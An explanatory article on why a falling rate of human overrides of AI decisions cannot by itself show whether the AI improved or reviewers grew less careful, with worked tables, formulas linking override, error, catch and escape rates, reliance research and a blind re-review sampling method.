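# Comparing how often people override AI with how often the AI is wrong

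## What an override rate counts and why it is ambiguous

An override occurs when a human reviewer rejects or materially changes an AI system's decision or recommendation. The override rate is the share of reviewed AI decisions that reviewers override. It is easy to compute because review software usually logs what reviewers do. The rate depends both on how often the AI is wrong and on how well reviewers notice its errors. A falling rate could therefore mean that the AI is making fewer errors or that reviewers are missing a larger share of them, and a log of overrides is not enough to tell which.

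The problem arises in offices like Nevada's unemployment agency. A worker who disputes a benefits decision gets a hearing by video call. Software that the state developed with Google then compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision for an appeals referee to verify, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). State officials said that the tool could cut the time needed to write a determination from several hours to five minutes in some cases, and that at least one referee would review each recommendation, Gizmodo reported. The rollout was delayed because the tool was less accurate than the agency wanted, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

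A hypothetical office of the same design handles 1,000 appeals a month. A year ago its referees overrode 160 of every 1,000 drafts, and today they override 80.

### Earned trust or eroding scrutiny

The AI may have improved, so that referees find less to object to in its drafts and miss no more errors than before. This would be earned trust. Or the AI may be much the same, but scrutiny may be eroding, with referees skimming drafts or signing them under time pressure and catching a smaller share of errors comparable to last year's. Both can happen together, in any proportion, and the log would contain 80 overrides in every case.

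Both readings are plausible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports internal figures consistent with earned trust in Claude Code, its programming agent (an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code). Between August and December 2025, average staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on staff's most difficult tasks doubled. However, Anthropic's own model judged which tasks were difficult and which had succeeded. The success rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes staff let through, so staff could have been scrutinizing the work less as well.

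In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the attention and skill that oversight requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper gives a mechanism for this decline and reasons to expect it, but does not establish how far scrutiny has declined in any particular office.

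The answer matters most where AI does most of the work and human approval is the remaining check. An official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress in 2026 that a trained employee, not AI or automation, decides every disability claim. At the same hearing, Nikki Budzinski, the ranking member of the House subcommittee, said that the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called the practice "untenable".

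An office under that sort of pressure will be tempted to take a halved override rate as a reason to review less. That would probably do little harm if the rate fell because the AI had earned reviewers' trust. But if it fell because reviewers were checking the AI's output less carefully, the office would be cutting back a review that had already stopped catching most errors.

### The four outcomes behind one number

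An AI error is a decision by the system that is wrong by a standard independent of the reviewers. Given such a standard, every reviewed decision falls into one of four groups. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls them correct adherence, wrong overriding, correct overriding and wrong adherence. The table shows how many of the imaginary office's 1,000 monthly drafts fall into each group, for last year and for each reading of the present.

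| The AI's draft | The referee | Outcome | A year ago | Now, if trust was earned | Now, if scrutiny eroded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts | Correct acceptance | 816 | 912 | 816 |
| Correct | overrides | Wrong override | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| Wrong | overrides | Correct override | 126 | 42 | 46 |
| Wrong | accepts | Wrong acceptance | 24 | 8 | 104 |
| **All overrides** | | | **160** | **80** | **80** |

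Under earned trust, the AI's errors fall from 150 to 50, and referees still catch 84 per cent of them. Under eroding scrutiny, the errors stay at 150 and referees catch 31 per cent. Referees therefore accept 8 wrong drafts in the first case and 104 in the second. The review log contains only the bottom row. To fill in the rest, someone has to determine, independently of the referees' clicks, which drafts were wrong.

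Even when the override rate equals the AI's error rate, people may not be overriding its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who overrides three of its recommendations. All ten final decisions are right if the person overrides the three mistakes, but six are wrong if the person overrides three correct recommendations. The example assumes a choice between two answers, so that rejecting the wrong one yields the right one. An unemployment appeal has more than two possible outcomes, so a referee can reject a wrong draft and replace it with a different mistake.

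Research on how people rely on AI has the same limit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two common measures of behaviour: how often people agree with the AI, and how often they switch their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or to switch. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so the researchers could see what the advice had changed. Most offices have no record of that first answer because, for example, a referee opens a file with the draft already attached.

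Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, does its damage through wrong acceptances. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. One of its examples is the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The system was ordinary software, not AI, but people kept trusting it despite substantial evidence that it was at fault.

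Referees can also accept a wrong draft for reasons other than automation bias. A referee with five minutes for a file may distrust the draft but sign it anyway, and another may sign because the file contains no evidence of the error. A heavier workload alone can therefore reduce scrutiny, even if referees' beliefs about the AI stay the same.

### What makes overrides hard to count

All of this assumes that the office knows how many overrides it had. The most common difficulty is partial edits. A referee might keep the draft's conclusion but rewrite the reasoning, or keep the reasoning but change the date benefits start. Only a *material* change counts under the definition, so the office has to decide whether changes to the outcome, the sum or the legal ground qualify, and apply the same rule in both years. If the override rate halves when the office introduces a new form or drop-down menu,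 the form or menu may have caused the drop.

The override rate also depends on when the log closes. A referee may approve a draft on Monday, then change their mind and reopen the case on Thursday. If the log closes at approval, the case counts as an acceptance, and the correction is recorded in another system or not at all.

People also redo the AI's work in ways that logs don't record as rejections. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use programming agents. One said that an agent that has gone off course does not recover when redirected, so the developer stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts again. Another writes the crucial code by hand when the agent's plan keeps missing the point, then gives it to the agent to build on. In both cases the developer corrects the AI before final review, so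 the version reviewed needs no override. The developers did a good deal of such work before that step, through settings, instructions and jointly drafted plans. A falling override rate may therefore mean that people are correcting the AI earlier. Logs can also miss many overrides, as they did in one hospital study.

Batch approval adds decisions to the count that nobody looked at. If a referee ticks forty drafts and presses one button, the log will contain forty reviewed decisions and no overrides. Programming agents go further, with a setting that approves every action automatically. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by the 750th session. The override rate depends on whether an analyst counts those actions as accepted or leaves them out.

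The override rate can change with the mix of cases, even if reviewers trust and scrutinise the AI exactly as before. FedScoop's *AI can help government work better*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical benefits office in which an AI "copilot" checks applicants' documents against the programme's rules and flags only the cases that need human judgement. Of the imaginary appeals office's original 1,000 drafts, 600 were simple and drew 12 overrides, while 400 were hard and drew 148. If the office, like the benefits office, sent only the hard ones to reviewers, its override rate would rise from 16 to 37 per cent. If it instead kept reviewing everything and used the AI for another 1,000 simple appeals, with overrides at the same 2 per cent, the rate would fall from 16 to 9 per cent. Separate rates for simple and hard cases would reveal the shift, provided that the office sorted cases the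 same way throughout.

### Overrides without errors, and errors by what standard

Even if the office solved these problems and had a perfect count, not every override would mean that the reviewer thought the AI had made a mistake. A referee may set aside a draft denial because the agency has suspended denials of that type while it rewrites a policy. A caseworker may turn down a sound recommendation for a training place because there are no places left. Or the reviewer may know something that the AI did not, such as what the claimant said on the telephone.

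Anthropic's figures on interruptions give some idea of how common such motives are, at least among programmers. Anthropic used a model to classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32 per cent of them, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, a category that includes both the AI's mistakes and facts it had never been given. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, the person had received enough help to go on alone, in 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 per cent they had changed their mind about what they wanted. Interrupting a task is a less definite act than rejecting a finished decision, so these percentages will not carry over to a benefits office, though the mixture of motives probably will.

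Errors need just as much care, because a draft can only be wrong by some standard. An office could check whether the draft applied the rule correctly to the file as it stood, whether it matches the best available judgement, such as that of experienced referees with ample time, or whether the decision stood in the end. Christopher Sewell, who directs Nevada's agency, had more than one of these standards in mind when he said accuracy matters because eligible people should get their benefits and a determination may end up in court, Carson Now reported.

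The standards can disagree about a single case. An AI draft might deny a claim because the employer's records show that the worker resigned. If the worker finds the letter of dismissal weeks later, the draft was right by the rule and the file but wrong by the result. If a referee had already heard about the letter and overrode the draft, the override was correct by the result, but it did not imply that the AI had misread the file.

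An override rate also depends on the unit being counted. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported accuracy of 94 per cent by issue and 83 per cent by claim, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). Both figures describe the department's whole claims process, including staff and software, rather than an AI alone. A claim can raise several issues, and a mistake on any of them makes the whole claim count as wrong. If every claim raised three issues and mistakes fell on them independently, 94 per cent accuracy by issue would give 83 per cent by claim. Error rates of 6 per cent and 17 per cent can therefore describe the same work, so an office can't meaningfully compare overrides per claim with errors per issue.

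### Activity in the review tool

An office that distrusts its override rate may look in the log for other signs that people are reviewing the AI's work, such as extra checks run, comments typed or pages opened. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable those signs are. In a laboratory, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a programming agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed a set of automatic checks but broke a requirement in the written brief. In a billing task, for instance, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

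In 65 of the 71 of these silently defective tasks with usable results, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but they repaired the defect in only 28 of the 71. Much of the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its own code was right. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, so high confidence was not a reliable sign that they had fixed it.

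Each person did the tasks in two rounds and saw the results of the first before beginning the second. People did extra checking on 92 per cent of the defective tasks in the first round and 91 per cent in the second, while the share they repaired rose from 28 to 51 per cent. A manager who tracked extra checks would have seen almost no change, even though the repair rate nearly doubled. Keyboard activity would have been misleading, since people who repaired the defect went without typing for 62 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for those who missed it. Time on task was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes for the defects people recognised and 5.8 for those they missed, though some of the difference presumably went on the repair itself. The tasks were small and the researchers had planted the defects, whose repair rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so we can infer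 little about real offices from the overall rate of 28 in 71. The weak link between checking and catching defects is harder to attribute to the laboratory, because working developers describe much the same thing.

Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treat passing tests as proof that the code is right, or judge the agent's plan and read little of the code. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Any log would have recorded this as a complete review. The researchers see such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and interviews cannot establish how many errors the shortcuts let through.

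Frequent intervention is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, although experienced users also approve more of its actions automatically. The company takes this as evidence that experienced users are actively monitoring it, but concedes that they may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input however closely they were watching.

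## How the override rate depends on the error rate

Three rates are enough to rebuild the appeals office's table of outcomes. The AI error rate, E, is the share of AI decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers override, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of correct decisions that they override. Errors that reviewers catch therefore make up h × E of all decisions, and similar products give the other cells.

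| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | hE | (1 − h)E | E |
| AI correct | f(1 − E) | (1 − f)(1 − E) | 1 − E |
| Total | O | 1 − O | 1 |

The override rate, O, is the sum of the first column:

O = hE + f(1 − E)

A year ago, the office's rates were E = 15 per cent, h = 84 per cent and f = 4 per cent. Caught errors made up 12.6 per cent of all drafts and false overrides 3.4 per cent, which add up to the 16 per cent override rate in the log.

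The escape rate, (1 − h)E, is the share of all reviewed decisions that are wrong but that reviewers accept, so it measures how much error the office lets through. A year ago it was 2.4 per cent, although reviewers missed 16 per cent of the errors they saw.

The log gives O, but the other three quantities in the formula are unknown. The office would also see an override rate of 16 per cent if the AI were wrong half the time and referees caught 30 per cent of its errors, with a false-override rate of 2 per cent. It would see the same rate if the AI never erred and referees rejected 16 per cent of its drafts. Measuring E independently rules out most of these combinations, but leaves one equation with two unknowns.

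The formula can be rewritten as O = f + (h − f)E. If the AI's error rate falls by one percentage point and reviewers behave as before, the override rate falls by h − f points. In the appeals office that is 0.8 of a point, so the override rate follows the error rate fairly closely. If reviewers can't tell the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones, h equals f and the override rate doesn't depend on the error rate.

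Some experiments come close to that extreme. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the four outcomes for an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, in which people made decisions with the help of an AI that was wrong about a third of the time. They found that participants in one group overrode roughly 13 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 15 per cent of the correct ones. If the AI had made half as many errors and participants had kept overriding wrong and correct recommendations at those rates, their overall override rate would have risen very slightly.

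### Three ways to get the same fall in overrides

Suppose an office's override rate drops from 9.8 per cent one year to just over 4 per cent the next. The table gives three versions of the second year, all consistent with the log.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 (a) | Year 2 (b) | Year 2 (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate, E | 10% | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Catch rate, h | 80% | 80% | 35% | 60% |
| False-override rate, f | 2% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
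| Errors caught, hE | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Correct decisions overridden, f(1 − E) | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| **Override rate, O** | **9.8%** | **4.2%** | **4.1%** | **4.2%** |
| Escape rate, (1 − h)E | 2.0% | 0.8% | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| Gap, E − O | 0.2 points | −0.2 points | 5.9 points | 1.8 points |

In version (a), the AI has earned the reviewers' trust. It makes fewer than half as many errors as before and reviewers catch the same share of them, so the number they let through falls in proportion. In version (b), the AI hasn't changed, but reviewers let through more than three times as many errors as before. If those errors are comparable with the first year's, reviewers are checking the AI's work less carefully.

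Version (c) is the awkward one, because the AI really did improve. Its error rate fell by 40 per cent, and an office that audited the AI alone would have good news to report. But the share of errors that reviewers missed doubled, from 20 to 40 per cent, and 40 per cent of 6 is more than 20 per cent of 10. With an error rate of 6 per cent, the office needed a catch rate of at least 67 per cent to keep escapes at the old level. (The catch rate may have dropped because the remaining errors were harder to spot, in which case the reviewers may have been no less careful.)

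Version (c) may be better or worse than the first year, depending on what the office counts. Reviewers also overrode fewer correct decisions in version (c). If overriding a correct decision always makes the final decision wrong, and overriding a wrong one always corrects it, then 3.8 per cent of final decisions were wrong in the first year and 3.0 per cent in version (c). The office became more accurate overall, even though reviewers missed more of the AI's errors. For a benefits agency, that may be a worse result if the missed errors are wrongful denials and the false overrides had mostly caused extra paperwork. Neither the escape rate nor overall accuracy measures how much harm each mistake does.

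### What the two totals prove

The gap is the AI error rate minus the override rate, E − O. Substituting the formula for O shows what it consists of:

E − O = (1 − h)E − f(1 − E)

The gap, E − O, is the escape rate minus the share of decisions that are false overrides. Neither can be negative, so the escape rate must be at least E − O, and false overrides must make up at least O − E of all decisions. For example, if the AI made 1,000 errors and reviewers overrode 413 decisions in total, they caught at most 413 errors, and at least 587 escaped.

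That is version (b), counted over 10,000 decisions. An office that knew only the two totals could prove that at least 5.9 per cent of its decisions were escaped errors. It could also set an upper limit on the catch rate, because h can't be higher than O divided by E. That limit is 41 per cent here, where the true rate is 35 per cent, and 69 per cent in version (c), where the true rate is 60 per cent. These limits need no assumption about how reviewers work or why they override, but both rates must cover the same decisions in the same unit. If E comes from an audit sample, the lower limit on escaped errors is only as precise as the sample.

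Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same limits with an example of ten recommendations, three of them wrong. A person who overrides four must reject at least one correct recommendation, and a person who overrides two must accept at least one wrong one. For larger numbers, they derive the range of final accuracy possible for a given number of errors and overrides. If the error rate and the override rate are both 10 per cent, final accuracy in a choice between two options can be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent.

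When the override rate equals the error rate, the number of escapes (AI errors that reviewers don't override) equals the number of false overrides (correct outputs that they do). This doesn't show how many escapes there are, since reviewers may be overriding the wrong cases.

In experiments, the override rate can be close to the error rate even when people miss many of the AI's errors. In another study that Schoeffer and colleagues analysed, the AI was wrong in 42.9 per cent of cases and participants overrode 40.4 per cent of its recommendations. But they accepted half of its errors, which made up 21.5 per cent of all their decisions. A second group saw explanations that highlighted gendered features of each case. Its override rate was even closer to the error rate, at 43.5 per cent, but its final accuracy was slightly lower, at 58.0 per cent compared with 59.5 per cent for the first group.

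Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a larger change of the same kind in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars, none of them dealers or appraisers, to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with AI advice on each. Three independent car experts had decided the right answers without seeing that advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was wrong on a quarter of them. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, with a written explanation for each.

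| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Override rate | 35.1% | 25.9% |
| Gap | −10.1 points | −0.9 points |
| Catch rate | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Escape rate | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw the fuller display overrode the AI almost exactly as often as it was wrong, but they caught a smaller share of its errors than people who saw only the verdict. The gap between the two rates closed because they overrode less both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. False overrides fell from 24.2 to 17.0 per cent of decisions, and correct overrides from 10.9 to 8.9 per cent. Accuracy rose because the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so agreeing with it more often gained more than it lost. Both groups still did worse than the AI would have done alone.

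The fall in the catch rate is less certain than the fall in false overrides. Across the four displays that Mishra and colleagues tested, the differences on wrong advice were small enough to be due to chance. When they pooled the groups that saw separate verdicts, the catch rate was 35.8 per cent, against 41.9 per cent for the groups that did not, a difference that just reached statistical significance. The participants were also amateurs judging cars they weren't going to buy. These limits don't affect the arithmetic, which requires only one case where the gap is close to zero and many errors go uncaught.

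When reviewers override the AI more often than it errs, the gap is negative and they must be overturning some correct decisions. They may still be missing many of its errors, so a negative gap doesn't prove that they are vigilant. The people who saw the bare verdict had a gap of minus 10 points and missed more than half of the AI's errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends both checking how often reviewers reject and correct an AI's outputs and reviewing individual cases. It warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good oversight.

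### Why h and f need the full table

An office can learn more from its totals by splitting them by type of appeal. Suppose it handles 600 simple appeals and 400 hard ones, with 100 AI errors and 100 overrides in all, so the overall gap is zero. The simple appeals have 12 errors and 48 overrides, and the hard ones have 88 errors and 52 overrides. Referees therefore overrode at least 36 correct drafts in the simple appeals and missed at least 36 errors in the hard ones, but these differences cancel out in the totals.

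Splitting the cases further, say by type of claim or by referee, can only raise these minimum figures or leave them unchanged. If the office keeps splitting until every case is its own group, the minimum equals the exact number of escapes, because each case has one draft that was right or wrong and one referee who accepted or overrode it. The office therefore has to match errors and overrides case by case to calculate the catch rate and the false-override rate. If one department sends head office only a total for audit findings and another sends only a total for overrides, head office can't calculate either rate, even if both totals are accurate.

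There is one shortcut. In a choice between two answers, every final mistake is either an escape or a false override. If F is the share of final decisions that are wrong, then F is the sum of those two and the gap is their difference, so

escape rate = (F + E − O) / 2

In version (c), F is 3.0 per cent and the gap is 1.8 points, which gives an escape rate of 2.4 per cent. Schoeffer and colleagues built a tool that solves the equivalent equations, and used it to calculate the four outcomes in Liu and colleagues' study from the published totals. The tool is therefore useful for reanalysing old experiments.

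The shortcut is less useful in an appeals office, where a referee may replace a wrong draft with a different mistake. It would count half of these cases as missed errors, although the referee caught the error in the draft. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore do not use their method to separate right from wrong overrides when there are more than two possible answers. An office that has judged both the draft and the final decision in the same set of cases doesn't need the shortcut, because it can already fill in the table.

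### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers usually discuss these outcomes in terms of appropriate reliance, which means following an AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance most commonly means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is then 1 − h, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is f, the share of correct advice that they reject. Raees and Papangelis call these definitions the traditional view and found them in 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

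Over-reliance and under-reliance can also describe totals. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" when people accept a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right (a positive gap), and "under-reliance" when they accept a smaller share (a negative gap). The same people can under-rely by the totals and over-rely case by case. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict on used cars overrode 35 per cent of its advice, which was wrong 25 per cent of the time, so they under-relied on it by the totals. But they also accepted 56 per cent of the wrong advice, which is over-reliance case by case.

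This conflict is one of the criticisms of the field in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers conclude that the person should have followed the AI more. Then they look at individual cases and find that most of the loss in performance came from following the AI when it was wrong. To address this, the paper separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

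An imagined, perfectly rational decision-maker can serve as a benchmark for how well people rely on an AI. She sees the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the facts of the case, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Her score is the best anyone could expect with that information. She is then scored again under a restriction: when the two answers differ, she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, though she can choose in which cases. The difference between her two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between her restricted score and the participants' actual score is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases.

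Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, people did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The override rate would have been a poor guide to that problem, because people could have overridden the AI roughly the right number of times and still had most of the same loss.

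The ideal override rate need not equal the error rate. If an AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and nothing in the file distinguishes those cases from the rest, reviewers who override at random will, on average, reject nine correct decisions for every error they catch. They would do better to accept everything, which would leave a gap of 10 points and an escape rate of 10 per cent. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make the general point that when errors have no pattern a person could detect, it is best to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. A large positive gap therefore shows that errors are escaping, but even attentive reviewers might not have been able to catch them.

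### When agreement is not reliance

Schemmer and colleagues also object to the traditional measures themselves. When a referee accepts a wrong draft, the draft may have changed the referee's mind, or the referee may have been going to make the same mistake anyway. The traditional measures count both cases as over-reliance, although the AI had no influence on the result in the second. Accepting a correct draft is just as ambiguous, because the referee may have judged the AI well or may have reached the same answer independently.

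To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They count only the cases where the first decision differed from the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) also count only these cases, arguing that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. For wrong advice, the two views compare as follows.

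| The person alone | After seeing the wrong advice | Effect on the AI's error | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Escapes | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong, like the AI | Accepts it | Escapes | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Overrides it | Caught | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong, like the AI | Overrides it | Caught | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

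Relative self-reliance measures resistance to wrong advice. Of the cases in which a person was right at first and then received wrong advice, it is the share in which they kept the right answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the right answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and then received correct advice. In one experiment that used these measures, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that the researchers had selected to be wrong half the time. When the advice came without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72 per cent and relative AI reliance was 30 per cent.

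Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. They gave up a wrong answer for a right one 30 per cent of the time and, if they kept their right answer 72 per cent of the time, they gave it up for a wrong one in the other 28 per cent. This suggests that they couldn't tell right advice from wrong and mostly preferred their own opinion, although Schemmer and colleagues read the 72 per cent as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice. With explanations, people switched 31 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong and 39 per cent when it was correct, which is at least some sign that they could tell the difference.

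The objection changes little for an office that wants to know how many errors get through. A claimant wrongly denied benefits is no better off because the referee would have made the same mistake unaided, so the escape rate should include such cases. The objection matters when the office asks why its catch rate is low. Suppose two offices each receive 100 wrong drafts and catch 40. Working alone, referees would have got 50 of the cases right in the first office and 80 in the second. With the draft in front of them, referees in both offices hold to the right answer in only 40. The AI's drafts therefore led referees to abandon 10 right answers in the first office and 40 in the second. The first office mainly needs referees who know more or files that contain more information, while referees in the second defer too much to the AI, which training in benefits law would not fix.

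Those two offices would need to record what referees decide before seeing the draft, at least in a sample of cases, because neither the catch rate nor a complete table of the four outcomes can distinguish one office from the other. Schoeffer and colleagues see drawbacks in requiring a first decision. An experiment that does so studies a different procedure from the one in many workplaces, and people who have committed to an answer may cling to it when they see the advice. A first decision also may not show what a person would have thought without the AI's influence. In a study where participants diagnosed imaginary patients with an AI's help, von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of the AI could affect the diagnoses people made before seeing its advice on a new patient. A referee who has read several thousand AI drafts may have picked up the AI's habits, including its mistakes,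 and will then agree with it even when working alone.

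## Measuring the error rate by blind re-review

The most direct way to measure an AI's error rate is to have other people decide a sample of its cases again. In blind re-review, they work from the file alone, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's, and the office then compares their answers with the AI's. In the appeals office, experienced referees with plenty of time would write new determinations for a few hundred old appeals. An AI draft would count as wrong if it differed materially from theirs, regardless of what later happened to the claim.

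### Choosing and preparing the cases

The office first lists every AI decision counted in the override rate and divides the list into decisions that reviewers accepted and decisions that they overrode. It then draws a random sample from each group. It samples accepted decisions because they include every error that reviewers missed, and overridden ones because an override doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. Since the samples are separate, the office can take half of a small group and a twentieth of a large one, as long as it records those fractions.

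To hide the two earlier answers, someone has to remove anything in the file that reveals them, such as the referee's notes, the letter to the claimant or a record of payment. They also have to mix accepted and overridden cases in one queue, since a re-reviewer who knows that a colleague rejected a draft has a reason to expect a mistake in it. The file should stop at the date of the original decision, so that evidence found later doesn't count against the draft.

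*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used much of this procedure to audit AI systems on 300 clinical cases. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently rated every decision in a stratified random sample, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The researchers then weighted the ratings to estimate rates for the full set. The annotators did not know which system had made each decision, and they saw no evidence that arrived after it. They did see the decision itself, because they were rating how much harm it could do, so a plausible recommendation could still have swayed them.

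An office that also wants to assess the AI's reasoning can split the re-review into two stages. The re-reviewer first records a determination, which nobody can change afterwards, and only then reads the AI's draft and marks any faults in it. The office calculates the error rate from the recorded determinations and uses the marked faults to help explain it.

Two people should judge each case without conferring. If they reach materially the same result, that becomes the reference answer. If they differ, a third and usually more senior person decides, also without seeing the AI's draft. If the third person concludes that both answers are defensible, the AI has made no error by giving either. The office should keep the original pairs of answers so that it can later work out how reliable its judges are.

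### From the sample to all decisions

Suppose an agency's AI made 10,000 decisions and reviewers overrode 4 per cent of them. The agency re-reviews 500 of the accepted decisions and 200 of the overridden ones.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Decisions re-reviewed | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| AI errors found | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Share wrong | 6% | 85% | |
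| Decisions that each sampled case represents | 19.2 | 2 | |
| Estimated AI errors in all decisions | 576 | 340 | 916 |

Each accepted case in the sample stands for 19.2 accepted decisions, so the 30 errors found there represent 576. Each overridden case in the sample stands for two overridden decisions, so the 170 errors found there represent 340. The escape rate is therefore 5.8 per cent and the AI error rate, E, is about 9.2 per cent. Reviewers caught 340 of an estimated 916 errors, which gives a catch rate, h, of 37 per cent. They also overrode 60 of the 9,084 correct decisions, so the false-override rate, f, is 0.7 per cent.

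Without the weights, an analyst would count 200 errors in 700 cases, an error rate of 29 per cent, and would calculate that reviewers had caught 170 of the 200, or 85 per cent. Both percentages would be much too high because overridden cases make up 29 per cent of the sample but only 4 per cent of the agency's decisions.

The estimates also depend on which cases happened to be sampled. With 30 errors in 500 accepted cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of accepted decisions that were wrong runs from 3.9 to 8.1 per cent. That means between about 376 and 776 escaped errors, and a catch rate between about 30 and 48 per cent. The same calculation for the overridden sample moves the catch rate by only 1.5 percentage points either way. If the agency can re-review more cases, nearly all of them should be accepted decisions.

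Even the favourable end of that range would be a poor result if the reviewers were supposed to catch most errors. But if the agency had estimated a catch rate of 45 per cent a year earlier, from a sample of the same size, it couldn't conclude that scrutiny had declined.

### What goes wrong when only suspicious cases are checked

Re-reviewing accepted decisions is dull because most of them are correct, so it is more natural to check cases that someone has already questioned, such as overrides, complaints and appeals. Favoring those cases causes verification bias, a distortion that arises when the result under test influences which cases get an independent check. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published what became a standard correction for it in medical testing.

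*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) studied warnings from prescribing software at 36 primary care practices. The software, which was rule-based and not AI, warned prescribers when a drug or dose did not suit a patient's kidney function. Over three years, prescribers overrode 3,221 of its 4,120 warnings (78 per cent). Clinicians examined the records for 289 of these overrides and judged 85 (29 per cent) appropriate. They did not examine any of the 899 warnings that prescribers had accepted.

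Suppose the 289 were typical of all overrides, and that an override was appropriate only when the warning was wrong for that patient. Prescribers then correctly rejected about 950 warnings and wrongly rejected about 2,270. If every accepted warning was right, the software was wrong 23 per cent of the time and prescribers caught all of its errors. If every accepted warning was wrong, the software was wrong 45 per cent of the time and prescribers caught about half of its errors. The study can't narrow this range because nobody checked the 899 accepted warnings.

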